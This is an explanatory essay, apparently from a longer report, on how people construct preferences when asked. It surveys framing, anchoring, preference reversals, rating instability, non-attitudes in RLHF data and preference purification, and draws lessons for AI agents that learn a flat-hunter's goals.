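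If Slovic is right, whoever asks the questions partly determines the resulting goal. The agent's designer decides how many flats to show, in what order, and whether to ask for a choice or a score, and each decision may change what the agent pursues. Armstrong accepted something similar about his synthesised utility function. To the extent that the goal comes from the designer's decisions, there was no true value for the agent to measure.

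Some answers are still better than others. An answer can be defective because the person misunderstood the question or didn't consider something she cares about. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" to guard against faults in how people construct them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, had earlier used the same comparison to argue that surveys about the environment should help people build "a defensible expression of value".

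Payne and his co-authors add that the code should depend on the purpose. An agent that predicts which listing the flat-hunter will click on should study her when she is hurried and distracted, because that is how she clicks, but an agent that will sign a lease for her should not study her in that state.

An agent can also make a constructed preference last longer. Simon et al. (2008) observe that a preference formed for one decision would constrain later choices if it lasted. The flat-hunter may forget by the weekend that she said "ten minutes", but an agent that has saved her answer will still be using it to filter listings in March.

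### A few values, and the rest worked out

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade ask what people have if they lack preferences in the economist's sense. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had given one answer in a 1991 essay, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" He described a range of positions. At one end, people have articulated values that answer any question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive answers to specific questions from them. In between, they have stable views on some fairly complex matters and work out the rest.

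Fischhoff thought the right position depended on the topic and the person. People are more likely to have articulated values on matters that are familiar, have consequences they have experienced, and do not put their roles in conflict. The flat-hunter may have an exact view on ground-floor bedrooms but only a general attitude to living near relatives. A designer who assumes the same position for every question will treat some of the flat-hunter's guesses as convictions, or keep asking her about things she settled long ago.

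In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2005), Fischhoff divides answering into four tasks: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more basic values, and expressing it publicly. The flat-hunter's answer of "ten minutes" could go wrong at any of these. "Quieter" might mean quieter at night or on average. She might overlook how badly she sleeps, or she might know what matters to her but be unable to express it in minutes.

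She also has to fill in whatever the question leaves out. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people facing a stylised choice add features to make it real enough to answer. If she pictures ten minutes with a seat and a book, and another tenant pictures ten minutes standing on a packed bus, their identical answers express different preferences. Narrow queries are especially prone to this problem because they leave out nearly everything.

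The basic values make some answers better than others, even if nobody has thought of those answers before. Suppose the flat-hunter cares about sleep and has never considered living above a nightclub. If she says in a hurry that it sounds fun, she has probably made a mistake, and can come to see that. De Font-Reaulx used the same kind of reasoning to infer that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom.

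It is less clear that such reasoning works when values compete. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, asked about values and treatment near the end of life. The median importance rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some of the ratings were barely related to the treatment patients said they would want. This may mean that basic values have little influence on treatment choices, or that patients had a firm priority the scale could not record because it let them give everything the top rating. In either case, an agent who knew only the two ratings of 10 would have no basis for choosing a treatment.

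In *Stable or dynamic value importance*, Howes and Gifford (2009) posted a questionnaire to local residents, with a scenario in which two values conflicted over an environmental matter, and analysed 276 replies. How important people judged the values to be varied with the situation, but the size of the effect depended on how strongly they had endorsed those values beforehand. This fits Fischhoff's middle ground fairly well, because the judgements should have varied less if people had a complete ranking, and earlier commitments should have mattered less if people were making everything up on the spot. However, the study used only one questionnaire about one sort of conflict.

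Sometimes a person's basic values may not settle a choice. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue against the usual assumption that people compare options on a common scale such as utility or happiness. If closeness to her sister and a life of her own have no common scale, the flat-hunter could reason flawlessly from both and still have no answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang has written about such hard choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that learning a single score from people's choices suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

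### Putting a value into words

In the accounts so far, a person's basic values stay the same while she reasons from them. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that they can change as she tries to say what they are. People rank their desires by strength, but they also judge some desires to be worthier than others. A man who overeats, for example, may see his struggle as a matter of dignity, and not just as a choice between the pleasure of eating and his health. He needs words to make such judgements, and his sense of what matters is often confused until he finds them. The words he settles on then partly shape that sense. Taylor nevertheless held that a person can describe what matters to him wrongly, and that a wrong description distorts his sense of it.

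Suppose the flat-hunter feels uneasy about living four streets from her sister, and tells a friend that she needs her independence. This sounds right, but it doesn't explain why she looks forward to their Sundays together. She then says that she is tired of always being the one who copes. Now her unease makes more sense to her, and it has also changed. She had been worrying about distance, but now she starts to think about what she would agree to do for her sister, and the flat may suit her after all.

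That sentence was not already in her mind, so this is not discovery as Plott understood it. But if she were simply making up a value, any description she sincerely adopted would do, and it would make no sense for her to say "that's not quite it". She can reject a description because it has to fit other things, such as what she resents, what she looks forward to, and how she behaves when nobody is watching.

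Taylor's argument relies on experiences like this, which is a weakness because people also recognise themselves in false descriptions. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues began to doubt his own answer when given a model's explanation of why it had scored him differently. A description can even become true because someone believes it. If the flat-hunter decides that she needs independence, she may start to see less of her sister, and a year later it will look as though she was right. So her feeling that the words fit is only modest evidence, though it is stronger if she still feels that way the next day and after a sceptical friend has questioned it.

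*In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that people hold environmental values that standard question formats don't help them articulate. A choice between two flats likewise gives the flat-hunter no way to say that she is tired of coping. If an AI agent sees her pass over the flat nearer her family and records "prefers distance from family", it has described her values without giving her a chance to reject the description. On both Fischhoff's view and Taylor's, the agent's goal can be better or worse even though no correct one existed beforehand, and the agent usually needs her help to tell which it is.

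### Deferring to someone who has not made up her mind

People often defer to others about their own lives because each person knows best what she wants. This reason is weaker if people construct their values when asked, because the flat-hunter may have no preference to know until she answers. Her answer also depends partly on the format of the question, so an agent that follows it may be following its designer instead. A designer might then conclude that, since the format will influence her anyway, it may as well steer her towards the flat that would be best for her.

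A person's knowledge of her own preferences is not a very secure reason to defer to her. If her preferences are facts about her that exist whether or not she has noticed them, an agent with enough data could come to know them better than she does, just as a doctor with a thermometer can know her temperature better than she does. Her opinion would then be only one more piece of evidence.

If nothing settles how a woman should weigh her sister against a life of her own until somebody decides, whoever decides is choosing how she will live. She has a better claim to make that choice than an agent or its designer, and her claim does not depend on how well she observes herself. In this respect, the view that people construct their values when asked strengthens the case for deferring to her.

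But it strengthens her claim to control how the answer comes about, even though it does little to support any single answer. "Ten minutes", typed on a phone in a queue, deserves little deference if she would have said "twenty" to a slightly different question. She does have a strong claim to know that she might have answered differently, and to answer again. If her answer conflicts with something she said earlier about sleep, the agent can still defer to her by pointing this out and letting her decide which to revise.

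Doctors face a similar problem. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent. This practice assumes that the doctor supplies the expertise and the patient decides by her own preferences. If she constructs those preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor influences them, even by stating only the facts. MacLean thought doctors should not decide for the patient, but should recognise that they were helping to form her preference, avoid dominating her, and talk with her for longer than consent normally involves.

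Few people would want such a conversation about every feature of a flat. If the flat-hunter has no view on the colour of the hall carpet, the agent can pick one, and she loses little control over her life. She can also tell it to decide larger matters, as people who are tired of choosing sometimes ask a friend to do. She then knows that the question was open and that the agent is deciding it for her. She does not know this if the agent presents its choice as a finding about what she wanted all along.

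## How much do the wording, format and timing of a question change the answer?

The flat-hunter might have said "twenty minutes" instead of "ten" if her agent had asked the question differently. How much this matters depends on how large and how common such shifts are. Experimenters have measured them for more than fifty years and found that they vary widely. Some changes to a question reverse most people's answers, while on easy questions people almost always give the same answer when asked again.

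### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce the inconsistency that Plott later expected practice to remove, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. One of their pairs consisted of:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

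On average the safer bet pays $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94, so neither is the better deal.

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but put a higher price on the riskier one in 88% of cases. Every time they had chosen a safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one. Their choices barely predicted their prices. Students priced the riskier bet higher 94% of the time when they had chosen it, and 83% of the time when they had turned it down.

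Indifference between the bets does not explain these reversals well. The students rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and they felt as strongly about the choices that their prices later contradicted as about their other choices. Carelessness does not explain the reversals well either, because it should have produced more of them in the opposite direction.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Price they named | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
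|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Reversals were less common when students said what they would pay for a bet instead of what they would accept for it. Sellers priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average payout, while buyers priced them slightly below it. The reversals persisted in the third experiment, where students played for real money, made each choice three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the riskier bet higher, at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said "Yeah". *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*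 reports the same reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas, even with bets that lose money on average.

Economists suspected that the psychologists' experiments were flawed, so Plott and David Grether ran a series of their own. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes these as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted under their stricter controls. Later market experiments reduced the reversals by changing the task. As Collins and James (2015) point out, Cox and Grether replaced the pricing question with trading among several people. An agent that asks one woman about flats cannot set up such a market.

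Asking only for choices may avoid preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various certain sums of money. They took the bet's value to be the sum at which a person was equally likely to choose either option. These values mostly agreed with people's direct choices between bets, and the few remaining reversals were small. When the same people named prices outright, the usual pattern of reversals was strong.

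An agent has a practical reason to stick to one format. If it has scores out of 100 for some flats and choices between pairs for others, pooling them may introduce contradictions that neither set contains alone. But Slovic's warning against treating choices as genuine and prices as distorted still applies, because answers to similar questions could agree because they share a bias, such as giving too much weight to whichever feature is easiest to compare.

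### Irrelevant numbers

An irrelevant number can also greatly change how much people say they would pay, an effect called anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real purchase might follow. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16.

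But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one. Their prices were in a sensible order even though the whole set had shifted up or down. Ariely and his co-authors suggest that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If she happens to agree to $25, she will offer more than $25 for a better bottle to be consistent with her earlier price. An agent that checked her answers against one another would therefore not detect that the first price was arbitrary.

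The students may not have known what keyboards cost. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered listening again for 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Hearing the noise several more times did not remove the difference.

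Later attempts have often found a much smaller effect. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would take. The fifth with the highest rolls asked for only about 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be chance. In the social security experiment, the top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement, found a large effect overall (0.825 standard deviations), even after allowing for unpublished failed experiments. But the effect was smaller, or absent, when the number was random or people had something to gain by answering well. Both were true of the social security experiment, so a threefold difference is probably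 not typical.

If an agent asks the flat-hunter whether she would go up to £1,700, she may take the figure as a hint about current rents and raise her limit. That is reasonable, since the numbers in an agent's questions are seldom random, but the agent will have helped to set the limit it then records as hers. It would do better to ask for her limit before mentioning a figure.

### Descriptions and missing options

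The wording of a question can change people's answers even when every number in it is relevant. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group preferred the first programme, although both groups were offered the same two programmes.

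Some people may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their preference more reasonable. But a designer who used only one of the two versions would still be confident about how people feel about risk, and would reach a quite different conclusion from a designer who used the other. Similarly, a question about a flat beside a depot might describe it as "undisturbed six nights a week" or as having "lorries on Thursdays".

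A question may also leave out the answer that people would most like to give. On the Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving driverless cars, visitors had to choose which of two groups a car should kill. Edmond Awad and his co-authors analysed about 40 million decisions from around the world and reported in *Nature* in 2018 that visitors tended to spare the young over the old, and showed some preference for women over men and for people of higher status. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in the same journal in 2020 that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the format. When they let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, a large majority did, including on age, sex and status. Awad and his co-authors published a reply defending their approach.

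One reason to force the choice is that designers need to know what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting somebody, and people can easily say "treat them equally" when their answer has no consequences. But a car can carry out equal treatment, for example by ignoring age when it decides where to steer. Leaving that option off the list hides a view that many people turned out to hold.

The two sets of answers are compatible. A woman may believe that cars should ignore people's ages, but that if they must take age into account, they should spare the child. The forced choice measures the second belief. Designers who build that belief into a car as her considered wish misrepresent her, even if they recorded every click correctly. The flat-hunter has a milder version of this problem whenever an agent asks "this one or that one?" and she wants to answer "neither", or "it depends on whether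 my sister is moving".

### Scores and rankings of AI answers

Companies that train language models on human feedback can ask people to score each answer on its own or to say which of two answers is better. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared the two methods in *Peering Through Preferences*, a study of an earlier generation of models. The preference implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison about 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. People tended to give higher scores to denser answers, but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers. A model trained on rankings also beat one trained on scores when judges ranked the models' answers, but not when they scored them.

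Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a seven-point scale lets a rater give two answers the same score while a comparison makes her pick one. Some features are also hard to judge in isolation. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsee and others about two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first got higher ratings. People who saw both preferred the second, because they could see that 5,000 jobs was a lot.

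That suggests a reason to prefer comparisons when people have no reference point for judging a feature, such as a street's noise level in decibels. Comparisons have the opposite weakness: they draw attention to whatever differs between the two options, which she may not notice once she lives in one of them.

### Asking again

Researchers can also ask the same question again on another day to measure *response stability*, which is how often a person gives the same answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their own most common answer to hard cases 86–88% of the time.

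In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They described each patient by eight features, such as number of children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes, and years of life the transplant would add. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results come from the 404 participants who completed three to five sessions and passed attention checks.

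When participants saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. An agent that asked only twice would get conflicting answers more often than these figures suggest. For example, someone who picks patient A 80% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

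In both projects, people tended to take longer over answers that turned out to be unstable, so haste does not seem to explain the instability. The longer times are what one would expect if people found those cases difficult. In the larger study, Boerstler and colleagues also let participants go back after each choice. Participants did so less than 2% of the time, so most of the changes were not accidental selections.

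Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Each model weighted the eight features, much as the flat-scoring formula weights rooms and minutes. Models from sessions further apart tended to make less similar predictions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Similarly, weights that an agent learned from the flat-hunter on Monday would fit her slightly less well by the following week.

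Comparing models in this way can exaggerate how much a person has changed, because 60 choices are not enough to determine her weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by generating choices from a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of these choices still disagreed on about 11% of possible cases, compared with 17–20% for real people. Too little data could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change. It would not explain why agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, so some people probably did change.

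Both projects asked members of the public about imaginary patients, and people may answer more consistently about their own homes than about a decision they will never have to make. The larger study's results include fewer than a third of the 1,410 people who began it, and those who come back for a third session are presumably more conscientious than those who don't. The sessions also spanned only about two weeks, which leaves little time for events that would change a person's mind.

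### Changes of mind and noise

Suppose an agent shows the flat-hunter the same two flats on five Saturdays. She picks the quiet one on the first three and the central one on the last two. If she is wavering at random, all five answers are equally good evidence, and they favour the quiet flat by three to two. But if she changed her mind because she was lonely after three weeks in a quiet sublet, only the last two answers count, and both favour the central flat.

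An agent that gives extra weight to recent answers will keep up with a woman who has changed her mind, but it will also mistake passing moods for changes of mind. An agent that averages all her answers will be less affected by her moods, but it will keep attributing to her a view she has considered and given up. This second mistake is worse than an ordinary wrong guess, because revising her view was up to her. Keswani and colleagues list some technical methods that favour the latest choices and others that resist noise, and observe that choosing between them requires knowing why the answers changed.

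About 200 of the 404 participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features and looked at only one or two, in which case their earlier answers represent them better. Choices alone seldom reveal which explanation is right, because both would produce much the same choices.

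Another 153 participants had unstable answers and shifting models. Software trained on each of these people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, than software trained on the choices of the steadiest participants. Its error rate for this group also rose over time in three of four tests. Keswani and colleagues split people at the median, so about half would have counted as unstable however steady everyone was. Some of these people may have decided which of two patients should get a kidney by judging each case on its merits, without fixed weights for a model to find, and that would be a reasonable way to choose.

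An agent can show the flat-hunter that her answers have changed and ask whether she meant them to. Her reply will not always be reliable, since people are good at finding reasons for what they have just done. But if she says "I tried living somewhere quiet and hated it", the agent learns something it would not learn from seeing her choose again on a sixth Saturday.

### People who answer without a view

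The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on some issues, people's answers to the same survey question changed almost at random over months. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that non-attitudes are common in the data developers collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

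Researchers searched PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored replies from AI models, for cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave it out or give it little weight |
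| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Repair the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

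The main reason to separate the four is that they call for different treatment. The person who scored the neutral reply 87 and then 54 may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. Both scores partly reflect her values, and a more specific question might show which consideration matters more to her. A better question about "Hi there!" is unlikely to uncover a value, because probably none was involved.

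The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases in which a person disagreed with herself, not among all ratings. That selection excluded settled preferences. The researchers also classified each case by judging from its content what a person could plausibly care about, so it is not surprising that they counted every inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude. And PRISM often showed people several replies side by side, so a rating may have depended on the alternatives. A plain greeting might deserve 100 beside clumsy replies and 50 beside charming ones, although it is hard to see how better alternatives could lower it to 10.

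In a second collection, PluriHarms, people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, people's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%.

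Ghafouri and colleagues also report a higher overall figure for this collection, with 36% of similar pairs scored at least 15 points apart. But nearly 60% of the observations behind that figure came from four pairs that differed in meaning. One of them paired a request about children tormenting a stray cat with a more graphic request about days of abuse. A rater who scores the second much higher is responding to that difference, not being inconsistent. The figures for the three equivalent pairs are the better guide, though three is a small number of pairs.

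### When inconsistent raters are left out

In PluriHarms, raters' inconsistency affected the overall results because their errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Strict raters would tend to look consistent whether or not they had thought harder, because the scale stops at 100 and someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Their consistency therefore doesn't establish that careful people see more harm, or that their verdicts are right. Removing less consistent raters might leave cleaner data, or it might just exclude the views of more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether such filtering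 produces a better reward model.

Inattention could explain some of the results, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that background and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Developers could also use statistical models that allow for different amounts of noise from different raters. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but object that such models would treat having no preference as having a weak one. They answer the complaint that repeating questions costs too much by saying that repeating even a small subset would help.

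Another reply is that human ratings now matter less. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process, mainly affecting style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while other stages train models on tasks with checkable answers. This limits the damage that noisy ratings can do to a model's arithmetic. It helps less with judgements of harm or tact, which have no answer to check against and on which people's ratings are least steady.

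Developers who collect thousands of ratings can hope that much of the noise averages out, but an agent that works for one person has only her answers. If she scored a kitchen 70 because the form required a number, the agent has no other tenants' scores to correct it with. The agent could let her say "I don't mind". This option matters for the same reason as equal treatment did on the Moral Machine. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of survey answers changes dramatically when people may say that they don't know.

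### What stays the same

People's answers vary most when the options are close in value to them. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna describe, Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same small gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One gamble had a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. One person always refused it when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, his individual answers were unpredictable, but he accepted more often as the prize rose.

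The kidney studies found something similar. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how differently that person valued two patients. On the hard cases, the smaller the difference, the more often people changed their answers. An agent can use this to decide what to ask twice. If two flats score nearly the same because they are alike, it may not need to ask again, since either will suit her. It should ask again if they score the same because one is near her sister and the other gives her more independence.

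People also differ in how consistently they answer. On the hard cases, some participants gave the same answer every time, while others gave each of two answers exactly half the time. An agent can learn how consistent the person it works for is, at least on that subject, by repeating a few questions early on.

Almost everyone answered the easy cases consistently. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had a dependant and would be able to work, while the second would gain 10 years, had no dependants and would not be able to work. Participants saw this case up to 20 times in two weeks and gave their own usual answer 99.6% of the time. On the study's other two easy cases, they did so 99.0% and 99.4% of the time. More than 99% of all the answers also favoured the same patient, so an AI could have predicted a person's answer to these questions without asking her.

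## Can consistent values be recovered from inconsistent answers?

An AI can follow a person's answers when they agree with each other, as they did on the easy kidney cases, but not when they conflict. An agent that has asked the flat-hunter forty questions will probably have some conflicting answers, and it still has to recommend a flat.

Economists had long used people's choices to measure what is good for them, so they ran into this problem when experiments showed how much those choices depend on wording and format. Many turned to *preference purification*, which replaces a person's inconsistent choices with the consistent preferences that supposedly underlie them. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economist treats the inconsistency as a mistake, caused by something like inattention or weak self-control, and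 reconstructs what the person would have chosen without it.

Correcting people's choices makes good sense for energy bills. In some markets, rival suppliers sell the same energy under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less, so we know which choices were mistakes and how to correct them.

Valuations of coffee mugs are a harder case. Infante and colleagues recount an experiment in which some students received a mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

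### How software purifies answers

An AI that fits a single scoring rule to conflicting answers also purifies them, even if its designer did not intend this. Thoma (2026) uses an example of three flats in *The precision fallacy* to show how this happens.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

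A renter who counts advantages will prefer D to C, because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She will prefer E to D, because it is larger and closer to nature. But she will also prefer C to E, because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature, so her preferences form a cycle.

Suppose the flat-hunter compares each pair ten times over several weeks, and her answers follow this circle, though less consistently when she compares C with E. Her agent gives each flat one score and uses the standard formula to find the scores that make her answers most probable.

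| Pair | Her ten answers | Chance according to the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| C or D | D nine times | D 60% |
| D or E | E nine times | E 60% |
| C or E | C six times | C 30% |

Scores always put the flats in a single order, so the agent ranks E first, then D, then C. It has treated six of her ten answers about C and E as slips, although nobody examined those answers and found anything wrong. If she had also chosen C over E nine times, all three flats would have received the same score. The agent would then have concluded that she had no preference among them, even though she had a firm view about every pair.

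The designer can detect the problem, because a model that predicts 60% where the flat-hunter answered 90% fits her answers badly. But the flat-hunter will not detect it if she sees only a message recommending flat E.

Infante and colleagues do not object to simplifying data to fit a model, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single home to someone who has two, but that doesn't show where the person really lives. An agent can likewise use a single score to draw up a shortlist, but it would be wrong to then tell the flat-hunter that she wanted E all along.

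### The inner rational agent

Purification assumes that removing the mistakes would leave a consistent set of preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists explain the faults in detail but do not explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on an imaginary customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him all four advantages and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy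 it. But if nothing settles how much health a given pleasure is worth, this knowledge does not determine which he should choose. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. His choices can therefore be as inconsistent as Joe's.

Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow system is the inner agent. They argue that it evolved later and may mainly help the fast system when that system gets into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect the slow system to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

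They make a similar objection to a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a model that allows for common distortions, such as giving small probabilities too much weight, then removes the distortions and uses the corrected model to choose. But people in such surveys are told the probabilities. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance is unlikely to say she believes the chance is 5%, so choosing as if it were 5% doesn't show that she holds a false belief.

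The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification as a way of measuring welfare, denied that it needs an inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. Asking him which situation reflects his true self does not help much, since his answer may depend on whether he is looking at his waistline or at the cake.

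Joe's regret is still some evidence of what he values. If he regretted the cake everywhere except at the counter, most of us would conclude that being at the counter had distorted his choice. But this requires comparing situations and deciding which ones matter, and in practice an economist or a designer decides.

Defenders of purification can avoid the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This answers the complaint about psychology because it makes no claim about how her mind works. However, there may be several equally small ways to make her consistent. Someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and intends to have cake could become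 consistent by giving up either intention.

A defender could break the tie by pointing out that health is generally good for people. That seems sensible, but the result then depends partly on what is good for people in general. This approach would not help the flat-hunter decide about her sister, because there is no comparable truth about how close people should live to their relatives.

Another possibility is that true preferences depend on context. The flat-hunter might truly prefer a quiet street while she works nights and a central one when she does not. Anyone trying to correct her choices would then first have to find out why they differ. Correcting her is straightforward if she misread the rent on one listing, but there may be nothing to correct if she saw the same flat differently after a weekend with her sister.

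### When nothing settles the answer

Thoma's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even if purifiers had the right theory of rationality and unlimited evidence. She grants that people ought to have precise, consistent preferences. But actual desires are often vague, like the flat-hunter's wish for a quiet area, or they conflict and the person has not settled how to trade them off. Several precise rankings can then fit the person's desires equally well, and until the person adopts one, there may be no fact about which ranking captures their interests. The precision fallacy, as Thoma calls it, is to infer that if someone ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely.

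A long row of flats that differ only in their fixtures illustrates how vagueness can make preferences inconsistent. The first flat is clearly tacky, the last is clearly tasteful, and neighbours differ by something as small as an ornate golden door handle. A renter who simply wants a tasteful flat is indifferent between any two neighbours but prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row. Her taste gives her a reason to draw a line but doesn't determine where it should go.

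Unsettled trade-offs cause trouble even if each desire is precise. Thoma describes two flats at the same rent:

- Flat A is small and far from nature, with a short commute and tasteful fixtures.
- Flat B is large and close to nature, with a long commute and tacky fixtures.

A renter might choose A after an annoying journey home and B after seeing pictures of the countryside at the estate agent's. If nothing determines how she should weigh the commute against the countryside, neither choice goes against her interests. Switching could cost her money, so she has a good reason to stick with one. But an AI that declared B her true preference and steered her towards it would be wrongly treating her choice of A as a mistake.

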